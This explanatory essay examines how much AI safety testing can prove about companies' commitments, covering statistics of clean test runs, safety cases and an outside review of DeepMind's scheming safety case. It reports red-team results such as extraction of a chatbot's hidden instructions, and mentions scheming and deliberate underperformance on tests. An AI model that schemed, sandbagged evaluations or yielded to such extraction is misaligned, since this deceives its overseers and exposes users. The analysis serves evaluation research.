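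One company's financial advice chatbot shows why tests should be repeated. It drew its answers from 84,000 documents. Over six weeks, the company rebuilt this collection three times, and the rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the language model had not changed. The Act requires a new formal assessment only after a "substantial modification", and it is unclear whether replacing documents counts as one. The software stores a hash of the collection and requires a new test when the hash changes.

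The checks also produced specific results that a general assurance of safety would leave out. Of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. The safety filter on a second system, which wrote marketing text, blocked 99.2% of openly harmful output but let through 34% of misleading claims that were technically true. Reporting only the 99.2% figure would overstate how well the filter worked.

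Running all the pre-release checks on the chatbot added about 45 minutes to each release. The chatbot's audit took 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures that the software had flagged.

Paul and Nandy compared the software's findings with those of a manual audit, but did not report how often the software would block a good release. That matters because engineers tend to switch off alarms that are usually false. They also did not follow the two systems afterwards to see whether blocking releases made them safer. They warn that a pass certifies only what the checks cover.

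### When a test result triggers safeguards

Developers of the most capable models use a similar mechanism for much larger dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A frontier safety policy describes a dangerous capability and the safeguards a developer must have in place before releasing a model that has it. If a model scores high on tests for that capability, the developer must add safeguards or delay the release.

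Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how a company can handle an unclear test result. Anthropic's tests had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the company said it could not clearly rule this out, though it had done so for earlier models. It therefore released the model with stricter safeguards, including measures to block help with such weapons and tighter security against model theft.

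Anthropic in effect placed the burden of proof on itself. If its rule had been to apply safeguards only once tests proved a model dangerous, it could have released the same model with weaker protection on the same evidence. A frontier policy that specifies a capability but not who must prove what lets the developer choose between these rules after seeing the results, when it has the most to gain from the lenient one.

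Anthropic ran the process and judged the outcome. Voluntary reporting gives outsiders limited help in checking such decisions. In the first round of the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, from February to April 2025, 19 organisations reported on their own practices, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. To check whether a developer had kept a promise about safeguards, an outsider would need the right version of the policy, the test results behind the decision, and evidence that the safeguards were working on the day of release.

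## Whether test evidence can support a governance commitment

Suppose outsiders do get all the records they ask for, and the records show that the system passed. They still need an argument to get from that result to the company's promise. Take a company that promises its customer service agent will not disclose other customers' data. A tester makes 3,000 scripted attempts to obtain such data, and none succeeds. To conclude that the company is keeping its promise, a customer has to accept six premises:

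1. The metric expresses the commitment. The tester counted as a disclosure whatever the company promised to prevent.
2. The tests cover the commitment. The attempts include every important way in which data could leak.
3. The threshold is right. No disclosures in 3,000 attempts is good enough for this promise.
4. The result holds in use. The agent treats real customers and attackers as it treated the tester.
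5. The tester and the record can be trusted. A competent tester ran the test and reported all of it.
6. The system has not changed since the test.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only 53% sure that all six are true.

### What the tester counted and tried

If the tester's software searches the agent's replies for names, addresses and card numbers from other customers' records, it would miss a reply confirming that the caller's ex-husband has an account, which many people would call a disclosure. It would also miss data that leaves by another route, such as another customer's address that the agent sends to a courier's software while its reply looks harmless. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which several agents work together, distinguishes seven channels through which private data can leak, and its large-scale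 experiments concentrate on three of them.

A test also needs to cover the different ways an agent can mishandle private data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists what a complete test would include. Testers would examine the agent's intermediate steps and its memory between sessions. They would try to reconstruct private data from innocent-looking answers, and to steal it with instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. They would also check whether the agent respects limits on who may receive data and for what purpose. Few evaluations cover more than two or three of the survey's dimensions. Even 3,000 attempts would give poor coverage if they were all direct requests for a neighbour's address. The tester should also make some legitimate requests, because an agent that refuses to discuss any order would get a perfect privacy score.

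### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests that produce no failures. If each attempt has an independent probability p of causing a disclosure, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives, to a good approximation,

p = 3 / n

After 3,000 attempts without a disclosure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate is 0.1%. An agent that disclosed data once in every 1,000 attempts on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing the test without a disclosure.

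Medical researchers use the same rule when they observe no cases of a side effect in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such studies, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Thoroughness also affects the upper limit for the agent, which rises from 0.1% to 0.125% if the tester's software detects only 80% of disclosures.

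The attempts also have to be independent, which they rarely are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that testers usually generate prompts from a modest number of templates, and that a model tends to respond similarly to prompts from the same template. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 25 variants of each of 120 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between variants. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent attempts and raises the limit to roughly 0.34%. If all the variants of a template always succeeded or failed together, the 3,000 attempts would be equivalent to only 120 independent ones, and the limit would be 2.5%.

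Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the promise. "Will not disclose" implies a rate of zero, which no finite number of attempts can establish. Supporting a promise of fewer than one disclosure in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts with no disclosures.

Kaur also says the amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks the agent's true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, and considers approving the worse agent 100 times as bad as delaying the better one. The regulator would need about 9,200 clean attempts, enough to make the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one. After 3,000 clean attempts, the lower rate is only about 4.5 times as likely.

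### A million conversations a month

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) turns test results into operational risk by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which gives the expected number of failures. Suppose the agent has a million conversations a month. If all of them resembled the scripted attempts, the clean result would be consistent with up to about 1,000 disclosures a month. If only 1% of them did and the rest carried no risk, the upper limit would be about 10.

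The hundredfold difference comes entirely from how customers behave, which the tester did not measure. Both numbers are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But assuming that the other 99% of conversations carry no risk is optimistic, since the agent might confuse two customers who share a name even when nobody is trying to trick it.

Kaur shows that a clean result puts no limit on failures in use without some assumption connecting test prompts to real ones. In a comparison of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

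Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. Someone who finds one wording that works can use it 10,000 times, in which case the average success rate across a tester's 3,000 wordings is a poor predictor of the damage.

### The tester, the record and the next update

A tester can show that a test can find leaks by first running it on an agent known to leak. Kaur calls this a positive control. Kaur says developers often build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a test found no leaks because the agent is secure or because the test is weak.

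The record also has to show what the tester counted. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer had given the exact numbers of failures and trials.

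Even a perfect test record describes only the version the tester examined. If the company connects the agent to a second database the next day, the 3,000 attempts provide no evidence about whether the agent would disclose data from it. Monitoring can partly fill this gap. Suppose the agent discloses data in 100 of its million monthly conversations. Staff who read a random 10,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one disclosure. Software could do better because it could check all million conversations, comparing the owner of every record the agent opens with the customer who is logged in.

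### What one failure proves

A single confirmed disclosure refutes the claim that the agent never discloses data, but a promise to limit the rate of disclosure is harder to refute. If the limit is one disclosure in 10,000 attempts, an agent that just meets it still has a 26% chance of at least one disclosure in 3,000 attempts, so one disclosure would be weak evidence that the company had broken its promise. Two or more would be stronger evidence, because such an agent would produce them less than 4% of the time.

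When several failures are expected, a single failure can count in a system's favour. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. A model with the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers, so getting only one suggests the lower rate.

Measuring very rare failures takes many test runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures. Those runs weren't enough to show whether extra training had made a coding flaw rarer, but a much larger sample showed that it had. The paper's method pushes the model in the opposite direction from the training until the flaw is common enough to count, then uses those counts to estimate the unaltered model's failure rate. This takes far fewer runs, but the estimate depends on the failure rate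 changing predictably between the altered and unaltered models.

Skilled attackers can also replace large numbers of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rather than unsafe rise ninefold. A tester would need about 4,400 scripted prompts to get as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team also broke acceptable systems 85% of the time, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make a red team's failure informative.

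### How a safety case works

Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to connect test results to claims of this kind. An assurance argument is a written argument that uses stated premises to link evidence to a claim about a system. A safety case is an assurance argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Railways, carmakers and the armed forces followed, and in 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases for AI a research priority.

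Hawkins describes the parts of a safety argument in terms that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced in the 1950s. For the customer service agent they might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The agent does not disclose other customers' data |
| Data | The evidence | No disclosures in 3,000 attempts |
| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | The attempts resemble what customers and attackers do |
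| Backing | Evidence for the warrant | A comparison of the attempts with last month's conversations |
| Rebuttal | When the claim might be false | An email with hidden instructions reaches the agent |
| Qualifier | How strong the claim is | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts succeed, with 95% confidence |

In a safety case, the company has to write down the warrant that links the data to the claim, and a reviewer can then ask for its backing. A press release can leave the warrant out. Besides tests, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparisons with other systems and evidence that explains a model's behaviour as support for a safety case.

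Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge an argument. A customer who produces a screenshot of a stranger's address rebuts the claim. A reviewer who finds that the test database held only one customer's records undercuts the argument. The agent might still be secure, but the 3,000 attempts are no longer evidence of that, because the agent had nobody else's data to disclose.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

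In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

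For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the safety case. They found an important one in the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Nobody had to hide anything for this to happen, because ordinary checks failed to stop the update. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because they set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion.

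The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, or specified whether the safety case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might add to it. The case also applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google.

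The reviewers could find these gaps because DeepMind had set out its argument in steps and published it, and they praise the company for doing so. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or had written it as research. If it was only research, some of their criticisms hold it to a higher standard than DeepMind meant it to meet.

They also recommend that a safety case state what would make it invalid. This matters especially for AI because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind assumed the model lacked when making its argument.

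### "Paper safety"

Safety cases have a poor record when companies treat them as paperwork. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a broader paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. But Haddon-Cave's review also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the Nimrod.

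Hawkins groups the main criticisms under three headings. Authors who start from the conclusion that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it. Companies often write the document after they have finished the design, too late for it to improve the design. Some companies also treat the document itself as the goal. Hawkins would require engineers to look for challenges at each step of the argument, have independent reviewers examine it, and update it when the system changes.

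Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and prominent critic of safety cases, has also argued that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Comparing industries is a weak test, since drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for its value is poor, and add that the same is true of most safety activities.

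The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system's retirement. They criticise AI researchers for using the method mainly to justify a release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because the test planes didn't crash. This is a good defence of safety cases done well, but it doesn't answer the worry that a company in a hurry to release a model will do them badly.

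### When a test becomes a target

Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target, can also undermine the service agent's test. Suppose 200 different wordings would make the agent disclose data, and the 3,000 attempts happen to include 20 of them. The company decides to release the agent only when it passes the whole test, so engineers block those 20 wordings one at a time. The number of failures in the test falls from 20 to zero, but the other 180 wordings still work. The rule of three no longer applies because the test has stopped being a reasonable sample of the agent's weaknesses and now includes only those the engineers have fixed.

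Prandi and colleagues similarly caution that safety training may teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests while hiding tendencies that more sophisticated prompts can bring out.

The usual reply to Goodhart's law is to keep some tests from the engineers. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test collections and control access to them. If the company had split its attack attempts at random and shown engineers only half, the other half would still have contained about ten working attacks after the repairs. Once the engineers had seen the results from that half, the tester would have to replace it. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to distrust an old public test, but not to distrust every test.

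### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (2024) shows another way safety scores can mislead. The researchers combined models' results on general benchmarks into a single capabilities score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by building a bigger model, and present ordinary commercial progress as progress on safety.

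Scores on tests of truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks rose with model capability, while scores on tests of bias, calibration and resistance to adaptive attacks correlated relatively weakly with it. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of the risk of helping with weapons.

This finding is less damaging to a governance commitment than it sounds. A customer wants the agent to keep data private and has little reason to care whether it does so because of special safety training or because a more capable model is better at checking who is asking. The correlation does undermine a company's claim that its safety work caused the improvement. Relying on capability to keep a promise is also risky, because a more capable agent may have access to more data and more ways to send it somewhere.

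### How much can testing carry?

The most optimistic view is that testing will be able to support most governance commitments once the science of measurement matures. The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to holding this view. It has refocused on improving that science and considers third-party testers crucial to trusted adoption of AI. *Safetywashing* also calls for more empirical measurement, despite its findings about existing benchmarks.

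Better science would help with the metric, the coverage and the match between tests and real use. It would not determine how many disclosures customers should tolerate, whether a company publishes a bad result, or whether it changes the agent the following week. These depend on political choices, incentives and management.

Kaur holds that tests can support narrow claims, and that testers can calculate which ones. If the harm rate is around 1%, a clean run of a few hundred independent prompts is useful evidence. If the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and 100,000 prompts is the practical maximum, no clean run can even double the odds in favour of safety. For such rare harms, Kaur wants companies to seek other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Barrett and colleagues go further for systems that could cause severe harm, arguing that tests of a model's behaviour, however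 good, can't provide enough assurance on their own, and that reviewers also need evidence about how the company develops and manages the system.

A harsher view is that testing mainly lends credibility to the companies that pay for it. *Safetywashing* provides some of the best evidence for this, although it calls for better measurement, not less. The view is most plausible when a company chooses the test, runs it privately and would have published only a good result, because the public then learns almost nothing from a pass. But the argument fails for a test that could have embarrassed the company, such as the one that found KBTG's staff chatbot recommending shares.

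Kaur's position fits present evidence best of the three. Unlike general optimism or general suspicion, it explains why a test that finds no failures can be informative about a common failure but nearly useless for a rare one. Its weakness is that the calculation needs an estimate of the harm rate, and nobody has a good one for the most dangerous failures.

### Outcomes, processes and promises to test

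Companies make three kinds of commitment, and the same test result has a different bearing on each.

| Commitment | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To an outcome | The agent will not disclose other customers' data | Tests, access controls, monitoring and reports of incidents |
| To a process | Staff will investigate every suspected disclosure within a day | Dated records of investigations, checked against the alerts |
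| To test | An outside tester will test every new version before release | A complete list of versions, with a dated report for each |

When a commitment promises an outcome, tests work best alongside evidence about how the system is built. If the company's database blocks the agent from retrieving records that don't belong to the logged-in customer, the agent can't disclose them, however cleverly somebody asks. An engineer can inspect the rule and try to get around it. Such evidence supports an absolute promise much better than another 3,000 test conversations would, though it doesn't cover data the agent can reach in other ways, such as through a shared memory.

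Evidence about processes also needs interpretation. *AIReg-Bench* reports only moderate agreement between the legal experts who judged its fictional documentation (0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and describes this as too low for strong conclusions. One expert gave an extract about a credit-scoring system the lowest possible score for compliance, while the other two gave it the highest. A log with dates and names leaves less room for disagreement than a description of what staff are supposed to do.

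A company can keep a promise to test a system even if the system fails the test. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a bias audit but no particular result. Frontier safety policies combine promises to test with promises about what the developer will do next, and readers can easily confuse the two. A company can truthfully say "We test our agent rigorously for privacy" even if it found a leak and released the agent anyway.

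The company in the example could make its promise easier to check by splitting it into parts. It could promise that the agent has no access to other customers' records, that staff will investigate every alert within a day, and that an outside tester will repeat the attempts with new wordings after each change to the model or its data. An auditor could check all of this from the system's settings and the company's records. Customers may still want a promise that the agent will never disclose their data. The company can make that promise too, provided it guarantees compensation if the agent does disclose data and doesn't claim that 3,000 attempts have proved it never will.
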